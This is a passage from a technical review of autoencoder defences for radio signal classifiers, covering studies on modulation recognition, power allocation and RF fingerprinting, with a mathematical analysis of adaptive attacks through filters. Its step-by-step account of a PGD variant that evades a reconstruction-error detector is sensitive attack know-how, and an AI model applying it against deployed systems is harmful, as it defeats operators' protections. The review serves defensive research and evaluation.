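On frequency input, the attack worked against VT-CNN2 at every margin, and the pre-trained network's accuracy fell steadily from 94% to 87% as the margin grew. This decline is expected if attacks transfer, since a perturbation that pushes a recording far past one network's decision boundary is more likely to cross another's. On I/Q input, VT-CNN2 itself recovered to 94% at the larger margins, presumably because the attack could rarely find a perturbation that met the required margin, so these results are weak evidence about robustness. At $\kappa=50$ the pre-trained network was almost five points less accurate than the undefended one, which suggests that pre-training had somewhat reduced clean accuracy.

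How pre-training compares with other defences depends on the data. Against the Carlini-Wagner attack with no margin, training with Gaussian noise did better than pre-training on I/Q input (96% against 87%) and much worse on frequency input (40% against 94%). Sahay and colleagues also used four modulation types from RML2018.01A (on-off keying, 8ASK, BPSK and FM). Pre-training performed about as well as their ensemble on these signals, while training with Gaussian noise did about as badly as no defence.

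### Filters placed before the classifier

A filter can protect a classifier that is already in service. In *Design and Verification of Robust Modulation Recognition Framework Under Blind Adversarial Attacks*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built one against "blind" attacks, where the defender doesn't know which attack to expect. The attacker might still know a great deal about the defence.

Their autoencoder has two extra operations in the bottleneck. It first calculates a threshold from the statistics of the encoded features and uses it to find abnormal activations. It then keeps only the largest features and discards the rest. The decoder rebuilds the signal from what remains. Performance was stable with the sparsity setting around 0.7. Zheng and colleagues trained the network on clean recordings only, with the loss

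$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}}+\lambda_1\mathcal{L}_{\text{sparse}}+\lambda_2\mathcal{L}_{\text{cons}}.$$

Training began with the reconstruction error $\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}}$ alone. The second stage added a penalty on dense features, whose weight $\lambda_1$ rose from 0.01 to 0.1. The third stage added a penalty for purified signals whose meaning to the classifier differs from that of the clean originals. Its weight $\lambda_2$ started at 0.1 and grew by 0.04 with each pass through the data.

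The test signals were simulated, with 12 digital modulation types and multipath fading (overlapping echoes). Zheng and colleagues put the filter before a convolutional network and before a transformer, a network that relates all parts of its input to one another. Accuracy under attack, with the filter in place, was:

| Classifier | White-box, targeted | White-box, untargeted | Black-box, targeted | Black-box, untargeted |
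|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 82.1% | 83.4% | 84.5% | 87.7% |
| Transformer | 83.2% | 85.7% | 86.1% | 89.4% |

Accuracy rose with SNR, and Zheng and colleagues describe it as stable for perturbations up to $\varepsilon=0.1$.

These attacks may have been weak. An attacker who will accept any wrong label can always use the perturbation designed for a particular wrong label, so an untargeted attack should do at least as much damage as a targeted one. The untargeted attacks did less damage in all four comparisons, which suggests that they were far from the best available. When Zheng and colleagues removed the autoencoder to test its contribution, accuracy under strong attacks fell by only 4.02 points for the convolutional network and 2.36 for the transformer. If nothing else was defending the classifier, the attacks had done little harm.

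The reported success rates for the untargeted attacks are also hard to interpret, because they are one minus the accuracy and so include recordings that the classifier would have misclassified without an attack. The abstract describes some attacks as white-box but doesn't specify whether the attacker computed gradients through the filter or only on the classifier. An attack on the classifier alone would be the simplest test to run and the least demanding of the defence.

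Other designs change how the filter rebuilds the signal. *Collaborative VQMAE* (Zhang, Song and Wang, 2025) combines a learned codebook with a masked autoencoder, which learns by filling in parts of the input hidden during training. *A Reconstruction-Based Defense Framework for Automatic Modulation Recognition* (Hong, Song and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs the signal to recover both its physical consistency and the features that identify its modulation. Liu and colleagues summarise both methods as improving recognition under attack, but they do not give accuracies or describe what the attacker knew, so their summary provides no basis for ranking the two methods against the other filters.

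*Mixture GAN For Modulation Classification Resiliency Against Adversarial Attacks* (2022) replaces the autoencoder with generative adversarial networks, in which a generator learns to produce signals that a second network mistakes for real ones. The paper reports about 81% accuracy under FGSM attacks.

The thesis *Adversarial Robustness in Signal Classification Through Vector Quantized Information Bottleneck* (Garuso, 2026) puts the codebook inside the classifier. According to its abstract, these classifiers consistently beat both ordinary ones and ones with a continuous bottleneck under several white-box attacks on simulated radio signals and handwritten digits. The attacks include "adaptive methods", but the abstract doesn't give their design or the resulting accuracies. The design matters because choosing a codebook entry is a discrete step that can't be differentiated, and an attack can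 fail for that reason alone if it doesn't work around the step.

### Detecting attacks by reconstruction error

Detectors reject recordings that the autoencoder reproduces badly and pass the rest to the classifier unaltered. In *Robust Automatic Modulation Classification in the Presence of Adversarial Attacks* (2021), Sahay, Love and Brinton combined a detector with adversarial training, in which the classifier also learns from attacked examples. They expected the retrained classifier to handle weak perturbations and the detector to catch strong ones.

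They used ten modulation types from RML2016.10b, a companion to RML2016.10a, at SNRs from 0 to 18 dB. Each recording had a total energy of 1 spread over 128 samples. On that scale, FGSM with $\varepsilon=0.01$ adds an energy of $128\times2\times0.01^2=0.0256$, for a PSR of about −16 dB. Kokalj-Filipovic and colleagues probably reached a similar strength with an $\varepsilon$ ten times larger.

Retraining improved the convolutional classifier's accuracy by as much as a factor of five for perturbations up to $\varepsilon=0.01$. The detector caught more than 80% of attacked recordings at $\varepsilon=0.01$ and nearly 100% under stronger perturbations. It wrongly flagged 2.48% of clean recordings. Sahay and colleagues computed the perturbations on the classifier alone, although they knew from image research that autoencoder detectors can fail when the attacker takes them into account.

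An attacker who knew the detector's design could try to evade it by shaping the perturbation to stay within the signal's own frequency band. Every layer of the autoencoder is a convolution with a linear activation, so the whole autoencoder is one linear filter, apart from constant offsets. The reconstruction error therefore roughly measures how much power a recording has at frequencies this filter reproduces badly. A signal with about eight samples per symbol occupies only a small part of the available spectrum, and an FGSM perturbation probably extends beyond it.

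Results from shortened recordings give some support to this reading. When Sahay and colleagues kept every fourth sample, which makes the signal fill more of the spectrum, the false-alarm rate rose from 2.48% to 18.85%. It fell back to 10.44% when they kept every eighth, so the rate doesn't rise consistently as the recordings get shorter. Receiver noise also spreads across the spectrum, and they don't give separate detection rates for each SNR, so it is unclear how well the detector distinguishes an attack from a noisier channel.

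Han, Qin and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Example Detection and Restoration Defensive Framework for Signal Intelligent Recognition Networks*, used both detection and filtering on RML2016.10a. Like Meng's *MagNet*, their system tests the reconstruction error and how much reconstruction changes the classifier's probabilities, as measured by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. It uses the results to guess whether an attack followed the gradient, like FGSM, or searched for the smallest workable perturbation, like the Carlini-Wagner attack. The system then uses an autoencoder to restore the recordings it places in the second group.

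| Attack | Setting | Test | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | $\varepsilon=0.2$ | Reconstruction error | 91.45% |
| PGD | $\varepsilon=0.2$ | Reconstruction error | 81% |
| BIM | $\varepsilon=0.2$ | Reconstruction error | 71% |
| Carlini-Wagner | No margin | KL divergence | 99.09% |
| DeepFool | Overshoot 0.005 | KL divergence | 99.90% |

The average of the five rates is 88%. Han and colleagues report that restoration improved recognition by over 40%.

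The near-perfect rates for DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner come from settings that favour the defence. DeepFool moves a recording towards the nearest class boundary, and the overshoot sets how far past the boundary it goes. With an overshoot of 0.005, or a Carlini-Wagner margin of zero, the attacked recording sits just past the boundary, so even a slight change by the autoencoder may push it back and sharply alter the probabilities. An attacker who suspected such a test could use a larger margin.

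The reconstruction test seems to have a high false-alarm rate. In a table of the share of recordings above each threshold, 38% of clean recordings exceed the threshold of 0.0006 used in the results above, compared with 80% for FGSM, 73% for PGD and 47% for Carlini-Wagner. At those rates, if one recording in a hundred were an FGSM attack, only about 2% of the flagged recordings would be attacks. Raising the threshold to 0.001 cuts false alarms to 7%, but detection drops to 34% for FGSM and 22% for PGD.

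The strength of these attacks is also hard to judge, because $\varepsilon$ can't be converted to a PSR without knowing the scale of the data. Han and colleagues presumably rescaled their recordings, since with a total energy of 1, a perturbation at $\varepsilon=0.2$ would have about ten times the signal's power.

### An attack on the classifier and the detector together

In *A Hybrid Training-time and Run-time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks in Modulation Classification*, Zhang, Lambotharan and colleagues (2024; journal version 2022) implemented Sahay and colleagues' defence, an adversarially retrained classifier with an autoencoder detector. They gave the attacker full knowledge of both parts, a test missing from Sahay and colleagues' study of the detector. They used VT-CNN2 and 1,000 test recordings from RML2016.10a, with all 11 modulation types at an SNR of 10 dB. The undefended classifier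 had a clean accuracy of 74.5%.

Write $g$ for the classifier, $h$ for the autoencoder and $T$ for the error above which the detector rejects a recording. The attack is a version of PGD that chooses its goal afresh at every step:

1. If $g$ still gives the true label, take a step that raises the classification loss.
2. If $g$ gives a wrong label but the reconstruction error of the perturbed recording $x'$, measured between $x'$ and $h(x')$, exceeds $T$, take a step that lowers this error.
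3. If the perturbation has grown beyond its power limit, scale it back.
4. Stop when $g$ is wrong and the error is below $T$, or when the permitted number of steps runs out.

An attacker who pursues one goal at a time doesn't have to choose a constant that balances misclassification against detection. But a step that lowers the reconstruction error may restore the correct label, and the attack can then alternate between the two goals until it runs out of steps. A stronger attack may therefore exist, and it could only make the defence look worse.

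Zhang and colleagues set the threshold so that the detector rejected 10% of clean recordings. They report an accuracy of 10% for the autoencoder detector under the informed attack. This measure counts attacked recordings that the defence either rejects or classifies correctly, so the detector rejected at most 10% of them, which is no better than rejecting 10% of recordings at random.

They don't tie the 10% to a particular perturbation strength. They compare the complete defence, including the retrained classifier, with their own method at a perturbation 10 dB below the noise, or about 20 dB below the signal. Their method, which combines a different form of adversarial training with a second classifier that rejects uncertain inputs, did about 30% better.

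The attacker's knowledge may not explain all of the difference between these results and the detection rates above 80% in the original study, because Zhang and colleagues also changed the dataset and the classifier, and used PGD where Sahay and colleagues had used FGSM. Testing the same system against a PGD attacker unaware of the autoencoder would have isolated the effect of that knowledge. Even so, this is the clearest radio test of an autoencoder defence against an attacker who targets the autoencoder and the classifier together, and the detector gave no useful protection.

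The result does not carry over directly to filters. Zhang and colleagues' autoencoder runs alongside the classifier, which still receives the original recording, so the attacker has to satisfy two separate conditions. With a filter, the attacker has only one goal, which is to find a perturbation that still fools the classifier after reconstruction, and can compute the gradient of $C(F(x))$ with the chain rule, as in training.

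### Which network each study attacked

The table covers the studies that give enough detail to judge what the attacker knew, at least in part.

| Study and defence | Signals | Network used to compute the attack | What the figures can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokalj-Filipovic and colleagues, pre-training | Four types from RML2018.01A, high SNR | The deployed, pre-trained network; also an ordinary network with the same layers | Resistance to one gradient step by an attacker with all the parameters |
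| Sahay and colleagues, pre-training tested again | Four types from RML2016.10a at 18 dB; four from RML2018.01A | VT-CNN2, without the defence | Resistance to transferred perturbations, including any benefit from using a different network |
| Zheng and colleagues, filter | 12 simulated types with fading | White-box and black-box, with the filter's part in the white-box attack unspecified | Accuracy under attacks of doubtful strength |
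| Sahay and colleagues, detector with adversarial training | Ten types from RML2016.10b, 0 to 18 dB | The classifier alone | How often the detector notices an attacker who is unaware of it |
| Han and colleagues, detector and filter | RML2016.10a | Apparently the classifier alone, using five standard attacks | Detection of standard attacks, at the cost of many false alarms |
| Zhang and colleagues, attack on the detector with adversarial training | 11 types from RML2016.10a at 10 dB | The classifier and the autoencoder together | Failure of the detector against an informed attacker |

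## Power allocation, device identification and the case for assuming an uninformed attacker

Many radio studies of autoencoder defences compute their attacks on the classifier alone, usually without arguing for that choice. Sahay and colleagues argued for it in their 2022 study of a denoising autoencoder for power allocation. The network they protected performs regression on users' positions rather than classifying signals, so their results can't be carried over to modulation classifiers, and the study is relevant here mainly for its reasoning about what an attacker can know.

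### A filter for user positions

A base station with many antennas can serve several users at once, but more power for one user means more interference for the others. Finding the best division of power requires a slow optimisation, so engineers train a neural network to predict the result from the users' positions. Sahay and colleagues simulated four square cells, each 250 m wide, with five users and a power limit of 500 mW per cell. Each cell's neural network receives the coordinates of all 20 users and outputs the powers for its own five.

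The attacker alters the coordinates until the predicted powers add up to more than 500 mW, an allocation the base station can't deliver. FGSM and PGD work as they do against a classifier, except that the attacker follows the gradient of the total predicted power. Sahay and colleagues trained the filter as described earlier, on unaltered positions and positions altered by ten PGD steps of 0.03.

The attacker in the main tests knew every parameter of the power-allocation network but didn't know about the filter. Under PGD with a step of 0.05, 99.27% of the allocations from Model 2, the larger of two networks, were infeasible. The filter reduced this to 24.01%.

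The defence's effect without an attack depended on how the base station formed its beams. Maximum ratio (MR) strengthens the signal at the intended user, while multicell minimum mean-square error (M-MMSE) also suppresses interference.

| Network and beam-forming method | Infeasible without filter, no attack | Infeasible with filter, no attack |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1, M-MMSE | 5.31% | 14.57% |
| Model 1, MR | 4.63% | 0.67% |
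| Model 2, M-MMSE | 9.15% | 20.64% |
| Model 2, MR | 5.97% | 2.69% |

The filter more than doubled the failure rate for M-MMSE on both networks, though Sahay and colleagues call the performance loss slight. The 24.01% failure rate comes from Model 2 with M-MMSE, where 20.64% of allocations failed with the filter alone and the attack added only about three percentage points.

It was also a very strong attack. One unit of the scaled coordinates is about 145 m, so ten steps of 0.05 along both axes can move a user by about 103 m, in a cell only 250 m wide. FGSM with the same nominal setting of 0.05 moves each user by about 10 m, so the study tested the two attacks at different strengths.

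Keeping the total under 500 mW doesn't mean that each user gets the right power. Every layer of the filter is linear and the narrowest has 16 units, so its output can vary in at most 16 independent directions, while 20 users have 40 coordinates. If the users move independently, the filter loses at least 60% of the variation in their positions. The paper's list of layers gives 20 inputs instead of 40, which would make the minimum loss 20%. Blurred positions may keep the total under the limit but divide it poorly among users, which could be why the filter seemed to improve results for MR even without an attack. A base station could also enforce the limit by adding up the predicted powers and scaling them down.

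Sahay and colleagues also tested an attacker who had access to neither network and computed the perturbations on a substitute network. In the strongest PGD test on Model 2 with MR, about 70% of allocations were infeasible without a defence, compared with about 11% with the filter. In some FGSM tests with M-MMSE, the filter made the attack slightly more effective.

### The argument for leaving out informed attackers

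Sahay and colleagues acknowledge that filters placed before image classifiers have failed against attackers who knew about them. They argue that wireless networks are different because an attacker will rarely know every processing module at a base station. An attacker might know the power-allocation network, since an operator could deploy a published one, but the researchers think the most likely attacker knows neither that network nor the filter. They therefore excluded white-box attacks as impractical.

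The assumption of an uninformed attacker has some merit for power allocation, because an outsider has few chances to probe the network. Its input comes from the positions of 20 users and its output stays inside the base station, whereas anyone can upload a picture to an online image classifier and see the result.

An attacker who doesn't know about a filter can also need much more distortion to fool the classifier. In *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*, Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2022) attacked an image classifier by sending it pictures and reading only the labels. The classifier alone could be fooled with an average distortion of 3.6. With a neural denoiser in front, an attack that ignored the denoiser needed 24.4, and one that took it into account needed 10.5. The denoiser still helped against the informed attacker, but about two thirds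 of the added protection depended on the attacker not knowing about it.

Carlini and colleagues see no justification for studying unaware attackers, but they hold that critics should test a defence under the conditions its designers state. By that rule, a successful white-box attack would show that Sahay and colleagues' results apply to fewer real situations than a base-station operator might hope, but it would not refute them.

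### Between full knowledge and none

The weak step in the argument is assuming that an attacker who doesn't know every module exactly will act as if there were no filter. An attacker can suspect that a base station cleans its inputs without knowing any of the filter's parameters. Sahay and colleagues rule out an attacker with full knowledge, but they test only one who knows nothing about the defence, not one with partial knowledge.

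An attacker with intermediate knowledge could train a similar autoencoder, put it in front of the power-allocation network and compute perturbations on the pair. In the main tests by Sahay and colleagues, the attacker already has the network. Beyond that, training the filter requires only the position data, which are public, and a few settings such as the PGD step. Their code is also published. If the filter is linear, including it in the attack takes little extra work, because it is just one matrix and a constant offset. The perturbations might not transfer to the real filter, but substitute autoencoders were enough to defeat Meng's *MagNet* on images. Sahay and colleagues could easily have tested this by training a second autoencoder.

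The way the attack enters the system is also hard to reconcile with an attacker who doesn't know the filter. Sahay and colleagues add the perturbation after the base station has received and rescaled the positions. Anyone who can do that already has access to the processing chain, probably close to the filter. They also suggest an outside attack that feeds false satellite-navigation signals to users' devices. An outside attacker could more plausibly be unaware of the filter, but would have to shift the positions of up to 20 users by precisely calculated amounts.

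Mobile networks are also becoming easier to observe. Open RAN is a set of standards that lets an operator build base stations from several vendors' parts and run third-party apps to manage them. *Black-Box Evasion Attacks on Data-Driven Open RAN Apps* (Gajjar, Khoja and colleagues, 2025) considers a malicious app that can read the inputs and decisions of another app on the same controller. The target was a network that looks for jamming in spectrograms, which are pictures of a signal's power at each time and frequency. The researchers assumed the attacker didn't know the target's design, so they trained several common image networks to imitate its decisions. The best copy agreed with the target 99.6% of the time. They used this copy to compute a single perturbation for all inputs, and at the highest strength tested it cut the target's accuracy to 37.3%. A perturbation computed from a copy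 with the target's own design cut accuracy only slightly further, to 35.8%.

An attacker who trains a copy this way doesn't need to know whether there is a filter, because the copy learns the whole path from input to decision, including any filtering. But Gajjar and colleagues didn't test an autoencoder, and a copy can match a filtered system's decisions on ordinary inputs without matching its response to perturbed ones. Their attacker also needs a lot of access. They list several ways to get it, including a compromised supplier, overly broad permissions and default passwords, and cite a breach at the Japanese operator NTT Com in which hackers reached information from nearly 18,000 organisations. None of their examples involved a stolen filter, but the examples make it hard to assume that an operator's internal systems will stay private.

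If the filter is a standard component, an attacker may be able to identify it by guessing. Sitawarin and colleagues start with two nearly identical images that receive different labels. For each candidate operation, they construct new images that the operation would turn into the same classifier inputs as the original pair. If the labels change, the guess was wrong. On public image classifiers, this took about 50 queries for the usual resizing methods, 70 for JPEG compression and 632 for resizing to an arbitrary size. But the method needs a list of candidates, and a privately trained autoencoder won't be on it. Sahay and colleagues' assumption of an uninformed attacker is therefore more plausible for a private filter, which is much harder to identify than an off-the-shelf one, at least for an attacker who can only send inputs and read labels.

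Even then, secrecy may only force the attacker to use larger perturbations. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) examines Magika, a classifier that reads selected parts of a file. When the defender secretly changed which bytes it read, attacks computed on the released model transferred much less often. Once the attacker used perturbations larger than those in the defender's training, nearly all the attacks succeeded again. A radio attacker would similarly have to transmit with more power, which helps the defender if the extra power makes the attack noticeable or exceeds what the attacker's equipment can produce.

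### Why a trained filter makes a poor key

Under Kerckhoffs' principle, a defender can still keep a replaceable key secret. *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* (2018) proposes an image defence that relies on such a key. The attacker knows the architecture, has the training and test data and can see the classifier's output for any input, but doesn't have the key to one secret block. The block applies a transformation that doesn't depend on the data.

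A defender could try to use an autoencoder's parameters as the key. But two autoencoders trained on the same data to undo the same attack must do similar things if they work at all, so an attack that gets past one may well get past its replacement. Learning one cryptographic key, by contrast, should reveal nothing about the next. Carlini and colleagues give a simpler example of a bad secret, a fixed random vector added to a network's output, which an attacker can find by subtraction. An autoencoder is harder to recover, but it also stays the same from one input to the next. Carlini and colleagues prefer fresh randomness for each input, because an attacker who knows how the defender draws the random numbers still doesn't know which will come next.

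*Gaming security by obscurity* (2011) is more sympathetic to secrecy. It observes that modern cryptography treats the attacker as an "omnipotent programmer" who will find any algorithm that breaks a system, and considers whether a defender can benefit from real attackers' limits. It suggests that the system should learn the attacker's methods and adapt to them. Sahay and colleagues' filter doesn't adapt after training, so it can only become less secret over time.

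### A transmitter that hides from an eavesdropper

Radio-frequency fingerprinting identifies a transmitter by its small hardware imperfections, and a transmitter may perturb its own signal so that an eavesdropper can't track it this way. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Erasing Radio Frequency Fingerprints via Active Adversarial Perturbation*, showed on a working LTE network that a transmitter can hide its identity by perturbing its pilot signal, a known sequence that receivers use to measure the channel. Altering a tenth of the pilot's elements could be enough, and no blocks were received in error. They computed the perturbations on the classifier they wanted to fool, so the transmitter was fully informed.

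Yuan and Sahay's *Robust Eavesdropping in the Presence of Adversarial Communications for RF Fingerprinting* adds a friendly receiver that also needs to identify the device. The transmitter uses the receiver's classifier to compute an FGSM or PGD perturbation, which it adds to the start of each WiFi transmission. The perturbation should transfer to the eavesdropper's classifier. The receiver removes it with a denoising autoencoder trained on clean signals and on signals perturbed at a PSR of −20 dB. The autoencoder serves much the same purpose as a key, since only the listener that has it is supposed to be able to identify the device.

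Yuan and Sahay used recordings of 30 WiFi transmitters, five trusted and 25 untrusted, and added the perturbations in software. The receiver and the eavesdropper each had to identify whether a signal came from a trusted device. Both were trained on signals from four days and tested on signals from a fifth. The eavesdropper had its own labelled recordings of the devices but no access to the receiver's parameters or autoencoder. It knew the design of the receiver's classifier in only one of the two settings tested.

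Without perturbations, the receiver and the eavesdropper were both right about 88% of the time. Perturbations reduced the accuracy of an eavesdropper who hadn't prepared for an attack to as low as 30% with FGSM and 20% with PGD. Yuan and Sahay report that the receiver's accuracy was consistently high.

They then gave the eavesdropper a countermeasure that cut each recording into short overlapping pieces, computed each piece's frequency content, and classified that instead of the raw I/Q samples. The perturbations fell mostly at high or low frequencies, depending on how the transmitter limited their size, while the new classifier relied mostly on middle frequencies. When the eavesdropper used the same classifier design as the receiver, PGD had no effect on its accuracy until the PSR reached about −19 dB, then reduced it to 60%. With a different design, its accuracy stayed near 80% under both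 attacks. For PGD perturbations at or below −20 dB, the eavesdropper was more accurate than the intended receiver with its autoencoder.

The reported precision and recall imply that about 77% of the test signals from known devices belonged to one class, so always naming that class would score nearly as well as the 80%. The comparison with the unprepared eavesdropper is more informative, because the same perturbations drove the eavesdropper's classifier far below 77%.

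The eavesdropper did this without learning the receiver's secret. It only had to suspect that the signals might be perturbed and examine them in a way the transmitter hadn't planned for. Yuan and Sahay leave out an eavesdropper that knows everything about the receiver, partly because they think such eavesdroppers are rare and partly because one could adopt the receiver's defence. Their second reason amounts to conceding that the autoencoder gives the receiver no lasting advantage. They did not test an eavesdropper that trains a similar denoising autoencoder on its own recordings. Such a test would show how much of the receiver's advantage depends on secrecy.

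The eavesdropper's success also depended on secrecy. In another test, Yuan and Sahay gave the transmitter full knowledge of the eavesdropper's method and classifier. The transmitter computed the perturbation on the frequency data and converted the result back into a signal. The eavesdropper's accuracy dropped to a low level as the perturbation grew stronger. The paper's theorem limits how much a perturbation can affect the middle frequencies, but it does not apply here because it assumes that the perturbation's power lies outside them.

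Each side did well as long as the other had planned for an earlier version of it. But the side that commits first has less chance to adapt. The transmitter has to choose a perturbation before sending, while an eavesdropper can store the recording and try other classifiers on it for years. At a base station, the filter's designer commits first, and an attacker can keep trying new perturbations for as long as the filter stays in service.

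## Mathematical analysis of a filter and classifier as one system

A filter followed by a classifier is a neural network with more layers. An attacker who has both can run FGSM, PGD or the Carlini-Wagner attack on the pair exactly as on a bare classifier. Gu and Rigazio noted in 2014 that an attacker can carry the gradient back through any preprocessing step.

### The gradient of the combined system

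Let $M(u)$ be the score the classifier gives to some wrong class, minus the score it gives to the true class, when its input is $u$. The label changes when $M$ becomes positive. With a filter $F$ in front, the classifier's input is $u=F(x)$, and the chain rule gives the gradient with respect to the received signal:

$$\nabla_x M(F(x)) = A^\top w,\qquad w=\nabla_u M(u)\big|_{u=F(x)}.$$

The matrix $A$ is the filter's Jacobian at $x$. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the rate at which the filter's $i$-th output changes with its $j$-th input. The vector $w$ describes how the score gap responds to changes in the classifier's input, and $A^\top w$ describes how it responds to changes in the received signal. Standard software computes this product automatically, so the attacker never has to construct $A$.

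A small perturbation $\delta$ therefore shifts the score gap by about $(A^\top w)^\top\delta$. We compare attackers with the same budget $e$, the largest Euclidean length $\delta$ may have, and assume that the classifier is close to linear, so that $w$ is the same at $x$ and at $F(x)$. Each attacker's best perturbation then points along the gradient that attacker computes.

| Case | Perturbation | Shift in the score gap |
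|---|---|---|
| No filter | $e\,w/\lVert w\rVert$ | $e\lVert w\rVert$ |
| Filter, oblivious attack | $e\,w/\lVert w\rVert$ | $e\,(w^\top A w)/\lVert w\rVert$ |
| Filter, adaptive attack | $e\,A^\top w/\lVert A^\top w\rVert$ | $e\lVert A^\top w\rVert$ |

Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues (2017), in *Enhancing Robustness of Machine Learning Systems via Data Transformations*, derive the same adaptive direction for linear filters.

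The oblivious shift equals the adaptive shift multiplied by the cosine of the angle between $w$ and $A^\top w$. The same rule applies to an attacker who trains a copy of the filter. If the copy has Jacobian $B$, the attacker moves along $B^\top w$ and achieves a shift of $e\lVert A^\top w\rVert\cos\varphi$, where $\varphi$ is the angle between $B^\top w$ and $A^\top w$. The copy needn't be very accurate, since a $\varphi$ of 30 degrees still gives 87% of the adaptive shift.

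### A filter that projects onto a surface

Suppose the filter moves each recording perpendicularly onto a flat surface, which is the ideal case of the low-dimensional-surface argument. Its Jacobian is then an orthogonal projection $P$, a symmetric matrix with $P^2=P$. Set $\lVert w\rVert=1$ and $e=1$, so that the shift without a filter is 1. The oblivious attack achieves

$$w^\top P w=\lVert Pw\rVert^2=s,$$

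and the adaptive attack achieves $\lVert Pw\rVert=\sqrt{s}$. If $s=0.01$, a defender who tests only the oblivious attack will find that the filter removes 99% of its effect. The adaptive attack keeps 10% of the effect, ten times as much.

The filter shortens the oblivious attack's perturbation from 1 to $\sqrt{s}$, and the classifier responds to the remainder with only $\sqrt{s}$ of its full sensitivity. The adaptive attacker avoids the first reduction by putting the whole perturbation along the surface, where the filter does not shorten it.

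An oblivious attacker facing this filter would need 100 times the amplitude to regain the original shift, or 40 dB more power. An adaptive attacker would need 10 times the amplitude, or 20 dB more power. For any orthogonal projection, the protection in decibels against an adaptive attack is half the protection measured with an oblivious attack. If $w$ pointed in a random direction, $s$ would be about the number of dimensions in the surface divided by the number in the recording. At eight samples per symbol, that ratio is 1/8, which gives 18 dB of protection against an oblivious attacker and 9 dB against an adaptive one. At two samples per symbol, the figures would be 6 dB and 3 dB.

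An adaptive attacker has no reason to choose a perturbation that lies far from the surface. Filters are usually shown cancelling perturbations of this kind, as in the image study *A combination of noise and bilateral filters* (2026). In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined Defense-GAN, which replaces each image with the closest one that a generator network can produce. They found misclassified images that the generator could produce, so a perfect projection would not have changed them. The real defence projects only approximately, and a separate attack on it succeeded 45% of the time.

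### A filter that makes attacks easier

An orthogonal projection can't increase the Euclidean shift, because $\lVert Pw\rVert$ never exceeds $\lVert w\rVert$. Other filters can. Take an input of two numbers, with

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad w=\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The classifier uses only the first number. The filter adds the second number to the first and sets the second to zero. An oblivious attacker changes only the first number and produces a shift of $e$, the same as without a filter. But $A^\top w=(1,1)$, so an adaptive attacker splits the perturbation equally between the two numbers and produces a shift of $\sqrt2\,e$, about 1.41 times the undefended shift.

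Training a filter to reconstruct clean inputs doesn't rule this out, because this filter reproduces them perfectly if their second number is always zero. Training on adversarial examples can even lead to it. Suppose the classifier's weights are $w=(1,-0.001)$. FGSM then changes the two numbers by $+\varepsilon$ and $-\varepsilon$, or the reverse for the other class. The filter adds the two numbers, so the perturbation cancels. No other linear filter has zero error on both the clean and the attacked inputs, so minimising that error would lead to this one. It stops FGSM completely, but an adaptive attacker with the same limit on each number can shift the score gap by $2\varepsilon$, about twice as much as without the filter.

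Sahay and colleagues' power-allocation filter has only linear layers, so the formulas describe it exactly, with one matrix $A$ for all inputs. The network that follows it is nonlinear, so $w$ still varies with the input. They trained the filter much as in the example, but limited the attacker's change to each coordinate rather than the Euclidean length of the whole change. Under that limit, the largest shift is $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute entries of $A^\top w$, and even an orthogonal projection can increase this sum. With $w=(1,0)$, projecting onto a line at 22.5 degrees to the first axis increases the sum by 21%. Whether their filter helps or hurts against an adaptive attacker depends on its trained weights.

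### From score shifts to attack sizes

The shift alone doesn't determine how large a successful perturbation must be. The attacker has to overcome the true class's lead after filtering, $m=-M(F(x))$. In the linear approximation this takes

$$e=\frac{m}{\lVert A^\top w\rVert}.$$

The filter changes the numerator $m$ as well as the denominator $\lVert A^\top w\rVert$. If it halves every input to a linear classifier with no constant offset, it halves both, and the smallest successful attack stays the same size. A useful filter must shrink inputs along the directions the classifier is sensitive to while keeping the classes apart.

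Such a filter is algebraically possible. Bhagoji and colleagues used principal component analysis as the filter and retrained the classifier on its output. They reasoned that a classifier needs large weights to get information from the low-variance directions that the filter discards, and that these weights help the attacker more than the classifier. They report that informed attackers had to modify inputs up to five times as much, and that accuracy on clean inputs usually fell by about 0.5% to 2%.

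Carlini and Wagner tested this defence on handwritten digits. For a fully connected network, keeping only 25 of the 784 components nearly tripled the distortion required for an attack. But an undefended convolutional network was more accurate and harder to attack. When they projected the images, mapped them back to pixels and trained a convolutional network on them, the defence gave no benefit. The fixed-$w$ analysis predicts some protection, but retraining changes $w$, and the new classifier may be more sensitive in the directions that remain.

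Gu and Rigazio found that their combined networks of autoencoder and classifier were easier to attack than the classifiers alone. They then tried to reduce sensitivity to small input changes directly, by training the classifier with a penalty on the derivatives of each layer. For one network, the attack still succeeded every time, but the average distortion it needed rose from 0.084 to 0.107. The error rate on clean inputs also rose, from 1.8% to 2.3%.

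Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, found a clearer relation between shrinkage and robustness. They studied image filters that use diffusion models, which remove noise in many small steps. To exclude the effect of randomness, they fixed the random numbers and let the attacker use them. Under attack, the classifier's accuracy was 0.1% with a filter that shrank small random changes to 64% of their size, and 43% with one that shrank them to 18%. The filters mainly shrank changes away from the image surface and largely preserved those along it.

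### Quantised filters and useless gradients

A small gradient can also make a system look safer than it is. The best denoiser in the earlier one-dimensional example, $\tanh(10x)$, has a slope of about $8\times10^{-8}$ at the clean input $x=1$, so the linear formula predicts almost complete protection. But a classifier that uses the sign of its input has its class boundary at $x=0$ with or without the denoiser.

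A filter that quantises its input has zero slope almost everywhere. If it rounds $x$ to the nearer of $-1$ and $+1$, its slope is zero except at the jump, where it is undefined. A codebook that always picks the nearest entry has the same effect on a long recording. PGD then has no gradient to follow, although a perturbation that crosses the jump can still fool the classifier.

Athalye and colleagues call such gradients obfuscated and describe three causes: operations with missing or incorrect derivatives, randomness, and long chains of computation that make gradients vanish or explode. They examined nine image defences said to withstand white-box attacks and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Their new attacks broke six of these completely and the seventh partially.

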